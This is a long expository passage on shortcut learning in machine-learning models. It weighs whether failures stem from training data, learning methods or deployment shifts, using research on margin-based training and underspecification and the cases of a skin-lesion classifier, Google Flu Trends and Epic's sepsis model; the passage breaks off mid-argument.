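The argument is strongest when a cue was valid in the setting the developers had in mind and that setting later changed. Suppose the development hospitals use model A for two years, then replace the X-ray machine on the ward with the sickest patients. Staff now place markers regardless of illness, and A's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. Before the change, A made ten fewer mistakes per 100 patients than B would have made. Afterward, it makes 35 more. If the number of patients per month is constant and all mistakes are equally serious, A remains the better choice overall provided that someone notices within about seven months (24 × 10 / 35), so the developers' decision was reasonable only if they could count on someone monitoring the model.

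In the original marker example, the argument is much weaker. The hospitals that later use model A have always placed markers regardless of illness, so their staff could monitor their own practice for years without finding a change to blame. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) separates these situations, using "population drift" for a population that changes after development and "selection bias" for development data that differed from the target population from the start. Its example of selection bias is a credit model built on data from cardholders who are mostly male and older on average, then applied to younger applicants. Calling this a change in deployment treats the developer's decision about where to use the model as if it were an outside event.

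The argument also fails if the cue never predicted the label in any real population, as with the early COVID-19 detectors. Their training images were not a fair sample of any hospital's patients, so there was no original setting in which the cues were legitimate evidence.

Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, takes the opposing side and hopes to build medical models on physiological relationships that stay stable across hospitals, such as the one linking blood pressure, flow and vascular resistance. By this standard, a warning system that relies on how often staff order laboratory tests has learned the wrong thing, even if it works well where it was built. Yet Vallée concedes that differences in care can affect disease, that removing them may discard useful information, and that some tasks may call for separate models in separate settings. The two sides therefore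 disagree mainly about how often developers should settle for a local cue, and less about whether one can be legitimate.

### A fault relative to the claimed scope

These cases suggest that relying on a cue is a fault only relative to the scope of use claimed for the model. That scope includes the patients, hospitals and equipment, the stage of care, the decision the model is meant to support, and the period for which it is supposed to work. Model A has no serious fault if its developers offer it only to the development hospitals under their current marking practice. If they offer the same model to hospitals in general, its reliance on the marker is a fault from the moment of release. Widening the claimed scope can therefore create a fault, and narrowing it can remove one, without any change to the model or its data.

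This position also determines how much evidence a developer must provide. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) recommends matching validation to the intended scope of deployment. Testing over time at one hospital may be enough to establish performance there, but a model intended for use elsewhere needs tests at other institutions.

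A developer could abuse this by claiming so little that no failure would count. The claim "works wherever markers indicate illness" would make model A faultless by definition, but it would hardly help a hospital that had never studied its own markers. A claim is meaningful only if users can check whether it covers them. It must also cover some period after the development data was collected, because that is when people use the model. Futoma and colleagues therefore require any clinical model to keep working over time at its own hospital. A claim covering several years should allow for the replacement of an X-ray machine, which is routine, but it would be harsh to require it to allow for a pandemic.

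Developers often don't know which cues their model uses. Model A's developers may believe that it relies on the lungs. They can name the hospitals where they tested it, but they can't warn those hospitals to retest the model when marking practice changes, because they don't know that the markers matter.

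## The view that the learning method and its tests are at fault

Developers choose the training data, a loss function (the formula that scores mistakes during training) and a procedure for reducing the loss, but they don't choose the cues that the model uses. Many rules fit the data, and the procedure arrives at one of them. Those who blame the learning method argue that it may arrive at a shortcut even when the data contain everything needed to learn the intended rule. They also blame the tests, because the shortcut and the intended rule may get the same score on test data from the same source as the training data.

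The marker example can't show that the method is biased toward shortcuts, because the marker adds information that the lung findings lack, so even the best possible classifier for the development data uses it. A fairer test of the method needs a task in which the spurious cue adds no information.

### A task in which the shortcut is unnecessary

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study tasks in which a stable feature completely determines the answer. One such task is identifying whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Gender is correlated with hair colour in the data, but someone who can see the hair doesn't need to know the gender. The best possible classifier for the training data therefore ignores gender, and it would work equally well if the correlation changed.

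Their simplest task is artificial. Each example has a correct answer y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input of 300 numbers, x = [10z, y, δ]:

- The first number is a spurious cue, z, multiplied by a factor B = 10. In training, z equals y 90% of the time.
- The second number is the stable feature, which is simply y.
- The other 298 numbers, δ, are random noise from a standard normal distribution.

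The researchers trained a linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, on 1,000 examples. They tested it on 1,000 other examples in which the cue equalled the answer only 10% of the time. A model that used only the second number would have scored 100% on both sets. The trained model scored 100% on the training examples and under 40% on the test, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

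| New examples | Share in training conditions | Share in reversed conditions | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with the answer | 90% | 10% | about 90% |
| Cue contradicts the answer | 10% | 90% | about 30% |

These accuracies imply a score of about 84% on new examples from the training conditions (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%). An ordinary test would therefore have ranked the stable rule, which scores 100%, above the trained model. The test isn't at fault here, because the developers had no better model to compare with theirs. They would have seen a score of 84% and no sign that 100% was possible.

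### Why maximising the margin favours the shortcut

Puli and colleagues trace the result to how standard training treats margins. An example's margin is the model's output multiplied by the correct answer, so it is positive when the model is right, and larger the more confident the model is in that right answer. The usual loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the margins even after the model gets every answer right.

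Earlier mathematical work had shown that when a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, this process brings the direction of its weights closer and closer to that of the maximum-margin solution. Among all solutions that give every example a margin of at least 1, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights.

A simplified case with only one exception, meaning one training example in which the cue contradicts the answer, shows why this solution can favour the cue:

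1. A model that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1. The sum of squares is 1.
2. The cue is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 is enough. The sum of squares is only 0.01, but the exception now has a margin of −1.
3. The exception needs another 2 units of margin, and its noise can supply them. Its 298 noise values form a pattern that no other example shares, and their squares add up to about 298. Noise weights that copy this pattern, multiplied by the correct answer and by 2/298, add 2 to the margin. Their squares add up to about 0.013.
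4. The other examples have unrelated noise, so their margins typically move by only about 0.12 in either direction. Slightly larger weights protect them and bring the total to about 0.04, still far below 1.

The maximum-margin solution thus relies on the cue for most examples and memorises the exceptions by their noise. A new exception has different noise, so the memorised correction doesn't help and the model follows the cue to the wrong answer. Puli and colleagues prove that this solution depends more on the cue than on the stable feature if the cue is scaled up enough and there are few enough exceptions for the amount of noise. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

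The same arithmetic fits their experiment less well. Correcting about 100 exceptions would take noise weights whose squares add up to about 1.3, which is more than the squared weight the stable feature needs. Maximum margin is therefore probably not the whole explanation. The order of learning may also matter. At the start of training, the cue's contribution to the output grows 80 times as fast as the stable feature's (10 × 10 × 0.8), so the model relies on the cue first.

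In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that once a network has memorised the exceptions to a shortcut, its training loss can fall to zero, and training then no longer pushes it towards a more robust rule.

### Making the margins equal

Suppose every example must have exactly the same margin, instead of a margin of at least 1. Any weight on the cue raises the margin where the cue agrees with the answer and lowers it where the cue contradicts the answer. The 298 noise weights would have to cancel that difference exactly on all 1,000 examples, which would take an extraordinary coincidence. The only solution left puts all the weight on the stable feature.

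Puli and colleagues turn this idea into four loss functions, which they call margin control. Each rewards a larger margin up to a point and penalises it beyond that. The simplest adds a penalty proportional to the square of the model's output. On the artificial task, a linear model trained with one of these losses reached almost 100% accuracy on the reversed test.

They also tried margin control on three public datasets. They divided each test set into groups by correct answer and spurious cue, such as waterbirds photographed on land, and reported accuracy on the worst group. In one version, they used group labels on held-out data to choose the training settings. In the other, they chose them without group labels, by accuracy averaged over the possible answers.

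| Worst-group accuracy | Bird type | Hair colour | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, with group labels | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Margin control, with group labels | 75.9–80.5% | 79.4–82.8% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Standard loss, no group labels | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Margin control, no group labels | 74.5–78.7% | 70.3–76.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

The ranges cover the four losses, and each figure is an average of only two training runs. Still, all four losses beat the standard one on every dataset, with the same training data. Even under the standard loss, changing two routine training settings moved worst-group accuracy on hair colour by more than 20 points, a difference that is hard to attribute to the data.

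### Simple cues and available cues

Many researchers explain shortcuts by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form of this bias in networks trained on purpose-built datasets with one simple feature and several complex ones. A feature counts as simpler if a classifier needs fewer straight-line pieces to use it. Scrambling the simple feature lowered the networks' AUC to 0.5, no better than guessing. The AUC stayed at 1.0 when all the complex features were scrambled instead, which showed that the networks had ignored them entirely.

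Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes early training but doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. They add that it can't explain their artificial task, where both features are equally simple. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) answer the first objection for one case with a proof in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analyse a small network trained on a task where the correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input predicts the answer alone, so the intended rule is relatively complex. A third input, the spurious cue, agrees with the answer in all but a small share of cases.

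The network learns the cue first, and its reliance on the cue grows exponentially. It soon classifies most examples with large margins, so those examples contribute little to further learning, and the network learns the intended rule more slowly. If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy on them tends to zero as the number of inputs increases, even with enough data to learn the intended rule had the cue been absent. When exceptions were more common, simulated networks eventually learned the intended rule but also kept the cue, in separate parts of the network. The learning method favored the cue in both cases, and the share of exceptions in the data determined whether the network also learned the intended rule.

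Simplicity is only one reason a network might favour a cue. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer in the training data) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). For example, a background that fills most of a photograph is more available than a small bird in the middle.

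To separate the two, they created data with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong in the input. They then measured how much more a model relied on the shortcut cue than the statistically best classifier would, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no excess reliance. A trained network scored 0.53, and deeper networks scored higher. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network also favoured the larger shape when its colour was the less reliable guide.

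Unlike the marker, the shortcut cue in this experiment was the less predictive of the two cues. An ideal learner would have used it less than the network did, so the excess is due to the learning method.

Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, which seems to contradict Puli's result. Noise probably explains the difference. Puli's inputs contained 298 noise values, which a linear model could use to memorise exceptions, while Hermann's contained only the two cues, mixed together.

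The procedure that adjusts a network's weights also affects whether it relies on a shortcut. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the classic procedure, with Muon, a newer and faster one. They trained a network with each on the same images of handwritten digits. Each image had a bright pixel whose place depended on the digit, so both the shape and the pixel predicted the answer perfectly. When they later put the pixel in another digit's place, the network trained with SGD more often followed the shape, and the one trained with Muon more often followed the pixel.

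Neither SGD nor Muon is safer in general. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helped when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when the pixel was brighter. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) adds that Muon also learns stronger features first when it uses small batches of examples, so batch size can also influence which cue a network uses.

These images also show a limit to blaming the method. Nothing in the training data indicates that the shape is the intended cue and the pixel is not. Some procedures suit the developers' aims better than others, but someone has to specify which cue is intended.

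### Models that score the same and behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue against ordinary tests in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may still behave differently on data from other sources. If both the marker and the lung findings had matched the diagnosis in every development case, models A and B would both have scored 100%, and something as arbitrary as the random starting weights could have decided which one the developers got.

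They contrast this with what they call a structural failure, in which the best model for the development data must use the spurious cue, as in the original marker example. In that case, identically trained models should all show the same defect. If only some of them fail, the data and the change in conditions can't explain the difference, because they were the same for every model.

In one experiment, researchers trained the same image-recognition network 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. On the standard test, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the altered images.

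Another of their experiments measured how much models relied on one spurious cue, the association between gender and occupation. They trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are, again varying only the seeds. All the versions did about equally well on the ordinary test, with ratings that correlated with human ones at between 0.87 and 0.90, so their scores gave no reason to prefer one version to another. The researchers then checked whether the models rated a sentence about a doctor, for instance, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. In some versions, the difference between the two ratings followed the actual share of women in each occupation fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.7. In others, the correlation was only 0.3.

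The problem persists in recent systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model to 460 hours of recordings six times, with different seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied between runs by 0.04 percentage points on held-out speech of the same kind and by 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. The run that scored best on the first test scored worst on the second. The seed could affect only the order of the training examples and which parts of the network were temporarily switched off during training. Most of the variation in the fairness measures they checked remained when the researchers stopped switching parts off, so the order of the examples was probably the main cause.

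Ginjala and colleagues did not identify which cues the different runs used, so their result shows hidden differences between models, but not that those differences were shortcuts. Training on a larger, more varied set of speech (960 hours) reduced but did not remove the seed's effect on accuracy gaps between demographic groups. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that if two runs of one model can differ significantly, medical imaging researchers need stronger evidence before they claim that one type of model beats another.

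However, the learning method can be at fault even when its runs agree. In Puli's artificial task, the standard loss would push every run towards the same cue. All the models might then fail together, as in a structural failure, even though the data contained a perfect stable feature. Retraining with new seeds, which can reveal that a process is underspecified, can't reveal a preference that all the runs share.

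### When a different loss function can help

Margin control works best when a stable feature determines the answer, and critics can fairly ask how often that happens. A photograph of a bird usually shows enough for a person to name it, but an X-ray may not show enough to diagnose a disease, especially if the correct answer comes from a laboratory test and the disease has left no visible sign. A spurious cue can then supply information that the image of the lungs lacks.

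Puli and colleagues reply that the stable feature need not predict the answer perfectly. The best classifier ignores the spurious cue as long as the cue adds no information about the answer once the stable feature is known. Some of the online comments in their third dataset are ambiguous, so there may be no feature that determines every answer, yet margin control raised worst-group accuracy there too. They leave a full analysis of this weaker condition to future work.

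Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, conclude that maximising margins is not the only major cause of shortcut learning. They study linear networks on clustered data in which most examples belong to clusters where the spurious cue agrees with the answer. The networks learn features associated with the larger clusters faster, and those features keep more influence after training. As a penalty on the squared output gets stronger, the model approaches the one that an ordinary squared-error loss would produce, which can still favour the cue.

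The two results are compatible because they assume different data. Puli's stable feature is exactly +1 or −1, so a linear model can give every example the same margin. Lim's examples vary within each cluster, so in general no linear model can give them all the same margin. When Lim and colleagues made this variation very small in a simulation, the relative size of the clusters no longer affected the result. Margin control may therefore help less when the stable feature is noisy, as it is likely to be in medical images.

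The squared-output penalty would not help in the marker example. Suppose a linear model combines the marker and the lung findings, each coded as +1 or −1, under the strongest version of the penalty. The marker's weight is then about 3.5 times that of the findings (0.76 to 0.22 under a squared-error loss), so the model still follows the marker whenever the two disagree. To get model B, the developers would have to add something missing from the development data, such as images from a hospital with a different marking practice or an instruction to ignore the markers.

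## Failures of systems in use and what investigators could establish

Much of the best-known evidence on shortcuts comes from models that were not in practical use. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening task, and DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt COVID-19 detectors from published descriptions. Both teams could choose the training data, retrain the models and alter the images. Investigators of a system in use can seldom do this. A company usually owns the model and keeps its details private, and staff who act on a prediction may change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. Three well-known cases differ a good deal in how strong the evidence is that a shortcut caused the failure.

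### Surgical ink and a marketed skin-lesion classifier

The firmest of the three findings concerns a commercial product that estimates the likelihood of melanoma from a magnified photograph of a mole. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Winkler, Fink and colleagues, compared the product's output for the same moles with and without doctors' ink marks on the surrounding skin. With ink in the picture, the product gave harmless moles much higher melanoma scores and wrongly flagged many more of them. Cropping the ink out of the photographs removed the effect.

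Because the mole was the same in both pictures, differences between patients, clinics or cameras can't explain the result. The test shows less clearly why the classifier relied on ink. Winkler and colleagues proposed that melanomas in the training images were marked with ink more often than harmless moles, which is plausible given how doctors use ink. But a classifier might also make errors when a picture contains any unfamiliar object, and only a count of marked moles in the training images could rule that out.

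The study recommended that doctors photograph a mole before marking it. It was an experiment on a marketed product, so it shows what the classifier would do with a marked mole, but not how often doctors gave it photographs of marked moles or whether any patient had an unnecessary operation as a result.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate current levels of flu from people's searches, ahead of official US figures based on visits to doctors. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes the method. An automated procedure compared tens of millions of search queries with past official figures and ranked the queries by how closely they matched. Some queries that matched well had nothing to do with illness, such as searches about high school basketball, which rose and fell with flu because both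 have a winter season. The developers left the basketball searches out.

Removing the obvious cases did not guarantee that the remaining terms tracked flu itself. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes the first version as part flu detector, part winter detector. The 2009 H1N1 pandemic began in spring, so flu no longer coincided with winter. Flu Trends underestimated the first wave, and Google revised the model later that year. One would expect a seasonal shortcut to fail this way, although people may also search differently during a frightening new epidemic than during an ordinary winter.

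From 2011 to 2013, by contrast, the estimates were too high in nearly every week. Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search service had caused the errors. The service had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both features could lead a person with a cold to search for flu. If so, the model's search terms might have been relevant, but Google had changed the link between illness and searching after fitting the model. Google attributed the errors more to heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season. It adjusted the model again and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

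Google never published the full list of search terms, so outsiders could not check whether the seasonal terms caused the 2009 error or whether the terms affected by the new search features caused the later ones. On the available evidence, a shortcut is a good explanation for the 2009 error but a doubtful one for the later errors.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its developers had trained it on pooled records from three healthcare organisations. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

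*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan, one of the hospitals using it. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics, the group it could have helped most.

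The Michigan team measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not by itself show that the model deteriorated when it was used in Michigan. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the discrepancy in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the US health authorities. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use.

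Some or all of the gap could therefore have appeared without any change in patients, equipment or practice. Reliability engineers would call the problem Singh described a specification fault. The developers had designed the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but hospitals wanted it to identify sepsis that clinicians had not yet recognised.

### Testing the model before treatment began

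The suspected shortcut is the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. An order for antibiotics reflects what a doctor already suspects, so an alert based on it gives the doctor no new information. Researchers call this label leakage because the input contains part of the answer.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for its effects in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions. In the last test, they kept only predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis).

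| Predictions counted | AUC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any of the four orders as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so a patient with an alert in the last test was no more likely to have it than a patient chosen at random. The timing matters because in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

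Other cues may have mattered more than antibiotics. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids), the AUC was 0.55. For predictions made before the first diagnostic order (a culture or lactate test), it was 0.49. Doctors may order a blood culture only when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the model may have picked up their suspicion from several inputs. However, diagnostic orders also tended to come earlier than treatment orders, and earlier prediction is harder for any model.

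The main rival explanation for the whole result is that the model had less information earlier in a patient's stay. The records of patients with sepsis contained a median of 22 orders for tests and drugs at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time the patients met the criteria for sepsis. Even a model with no shortcut would do worse with less information.

Kamran and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by building a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Between the second and third tests, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model's drop shows how much harder the earlier task is, the other 0.06 of the Epic model's drop can be attributed to its reliance on clinicians' behaviour. This estimate is rough because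 the two models differed in other ways and nurses may check a patient more closely when they are worried.

The evaluation method may also have lowered both models' results, because it used the highest score from each stay before the cut-off. The cut-off typically came within hours of admission for patients with sepsis, while patients without sepsis might collect scores for days and so have more chances of a high one. This could help explain why an AUC fell below 0.5, the level of guessing.

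The direct test would have been to delete the orders from patients' records and recalculate the scores, much as Winkler's team compared the same mole with and without ink. Kamran and colleagues instead used the scores that the hospital's system had produced, and interpreted them cautiously. The University of Michigan's headline, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), includes the qualifier "may", and Jenna Wiens, a senior member of the team, said that they "suspect" the data encoded clinicians' suspicion.

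Epic disputed the practical importance of the finding. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the company pointed to other hospitals that had used the same model in different workflows. In published results, those hospitals reported that the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% and that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. These results don't refute the Michigan study, because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion could still help if it brings a nurse or pharmacist to the bedside sooner, though it wouldn't help patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis.

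### Differences between hospitals and the effect of COVID-19

Other studies of the model found differences in performance that could be explained without a shortcut. Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. If so, even a model with sound inputs might do worse in those hospitals.

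Michigan switched off the alert in April 2020 after nurses complained about too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then compared alert numbers three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This can't explain the whole rise in the share of patients with alerts. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to about 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). But daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, so the hospitals must also have had more patients with high scores.

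The researchers did not measure accuracy, so they did not establish whether those scores were wrong. Severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so the scores may have been correct. The researchers considered dataset shift a possible explanation, and noted that even accurate alerts might be of limited use when hospitals had designed their response around bacterial infections. The evidence establishes that conditions changed and workload increased, but not that the change activated a shortcut in the model.

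### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in August 2022. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), that work on it had begun in February 2021, four months before the critical Michigan study appeared. The spokesperson also said the company had adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. The new version uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records.

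In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. It had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. They list three possible reasons for the first version's poor results: antibiotics among the inputs, labels that did not reflect clinical sepsis, and limited ability to generalize to new sites.

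They also checked how well the new version predicted sepsis before clinicians showed signs of recognising it, which they dated to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is good evidence that the new version depends much less on seeing those orders first. In Kamran's similar test at Michigan, the first version's AUC fell by 0.15, although that test used different patients and another definition of sepsis.

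We cannot tell from the improvement which of the three suspected faults mattered most, because Epic changed the definition, the type of model and the tuning together. All four health systems had also tuned the model before the study, so the researchers could not say how it performs without tuning. If Epic had changed only the inputs, the comparison would have come much closer to isolating the shortcut.

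The evaluation of the redesigned version still depends on clinicians' behaviour. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria used in the study, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff take a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated count as not having had it. An alert could also prompt staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that later confirm it. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

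Performance still varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory, in Atlanta, needed one of 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and following this advice excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the study.

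In August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, and 95 had the second. Those still using the first may have tested it locally and found it good enough. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, which leaves room for disagreement about how well the model works. But the lowest figure matches Kamran's result for predictions before treatment, so the range reflects differences both between hospitals and in how researchers tested the model.

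### How incident databases record causes

Researchers studied sepsis prediction for years, but for most failures of AI systems, a few news reports are the only record, and incident databases have to rely on them. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI. Volunteers and researchers add labels under several schemes, including Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which covers technical causes.

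Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, explain how an annotator infers the cause of a failure. The annotator first records the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports nearly always reveal. They then look up earlier incidents with the same goal and use them, along with expert knowledge, to infer the likely technology and then the likely cause.

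The worked example is the arrest of a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". News reports mentioned neural networks and the many dialects of Arabic. The annotators added two causes, "distributional bias" and "limited training data", which they inferred from similar incidents and known weaknesses of translation systems. Both are reasonable guesses, but nobody had inspected Facebook's data.

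Pittaras and McGregor note that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident, so every label carries a degree of confidence. A "known" cause almost certainly contributed to the failure, and a "potential" cause probably did. In their early work, they used the two kinds of label about equally often.

In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page showed "generalization failure" as the most common known technical cause, with 68 incidents, followed by "unsafe exposure or access" (47), "lack of transparency" (42) and "distributional bias" (39). It listed generalization failure as a potential cause of another 24 incidents.

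### Why the labels cannot be used to count shortcuts

Those 68 incidents set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of shortcuts. A model can fail to generalise without relying on a misleading cue, for instance when it meets an object it has never seen. Annotators may also have filed some shortcuts under "distributional bias" or "limited dataset". Adding the categories together would not help, since one incident can have several causes.

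The labels also cover only part of the database. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted GMF labels on 188 of more than 750 incidents. Annotators consult earlier labels when they choose new ones, so a doubtful judgement about one translation system can influence the next, and 68 labels amount to fewer than 68 independent findings.

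Incidents are an awkward unit for counting failures. The Epic sepsis model has a single entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 123*, although hundreds of hospitals used it. Car accidents involving the same model of self-driving vehicle may each have their own entry. A dormant fault is also hard to date. The database gives 1 August 2021 for the sepsis model, about three years after its release and two months after the Michigan study was published, which reflects when the public learned of the fault more than when it began.

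Incident descriptions can omit the cause of a failure. The summary in the OECD's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Algorithm Fails to Accurately Detect Deadly Infections in Hospitals* (2021), from another incident monitor, covers missed cases, false alarms and alert fatigue but gives no cause, so someone searching such summaries for shortcuts would miss it.

Reported repairs are equally weak evidence of what caused a failure. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next*, collected 9,705 entries from three incident databases and classified the responses described in one media article per entry. They did not check whether anyone had carried out the responses or whether they had worked. Even if a company did retrain a model after a failure, that alone would not show that the training data was at fault.

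Better access would help, but a legal duty to report would not fill every gap. Paeth and colleagues point out that developers may not have kept records of their system's inputs and outputs, and that a customer may have modified the system. Claiming that a system caused a harm also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which investigators can't establish from a report of the event. For shortcuts, the most useful addition would be a record of whether anyone had rerun the system with only the suspected cue changed. The GMF scheme has no separate field for this.

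## How far a drop in performance can be divided between model and shift

The failure in the marker example required both a model that relied on the marker and hospitals where the marker was unrelated to illness. Model A would have kept its 95% accuracy if marking practice had been the same everywhere, and the difference in practice would not have mattered if the hospitals had used model B. Philosophers call it causal selection when people single out one of an event's several necessary conditions as the cause.

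### Why people pick different causes

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré discuss this habit in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips, because she wants to know why he is ill today when he is usually well. His doctor, who wants to know why this man is ill when other people can eat parsnips, blames the ulcer. The wife and the doctor agree on the facts but compare the case with different alternatives.

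The dispute over model A is similar. Comparing the hospitals where A works with those where it fails shows a difference in how the hospitals use markers, while comparing A with B on the same patients shows that A relies on the marker.

Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that norms influence which comparison people make. People tend to single out the condition that departed from what usually happens, what the rules allow or how a device should work. In one of their cases, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery. People tend to say that the red wire caused the short circuit, although the black wire was just as necessary. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because the abnormal condition is often the better one to change.

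The standard for judging a model depends largely on its claimed scope of use, so people who disagree about that scope will attribute a drop in performance to different causes. No measurement can settle that part of the disagreement.

A measurement could settle whether a differently trained model would have stayed accurate after the same change in deployment. People who blame the training data or the learning method expect that it would, while those who blame the change expect that any reasonable model would have lost accuracy.

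### Two models in two settings

Dividing a drop in performance between model and shift requires a comparison model and both models' scores in development and in use. In the marker example, model A scores 95% in development and 50% in use, and model B scores 85% in both.

Model A's loss of 45 points is the sum of three differences:

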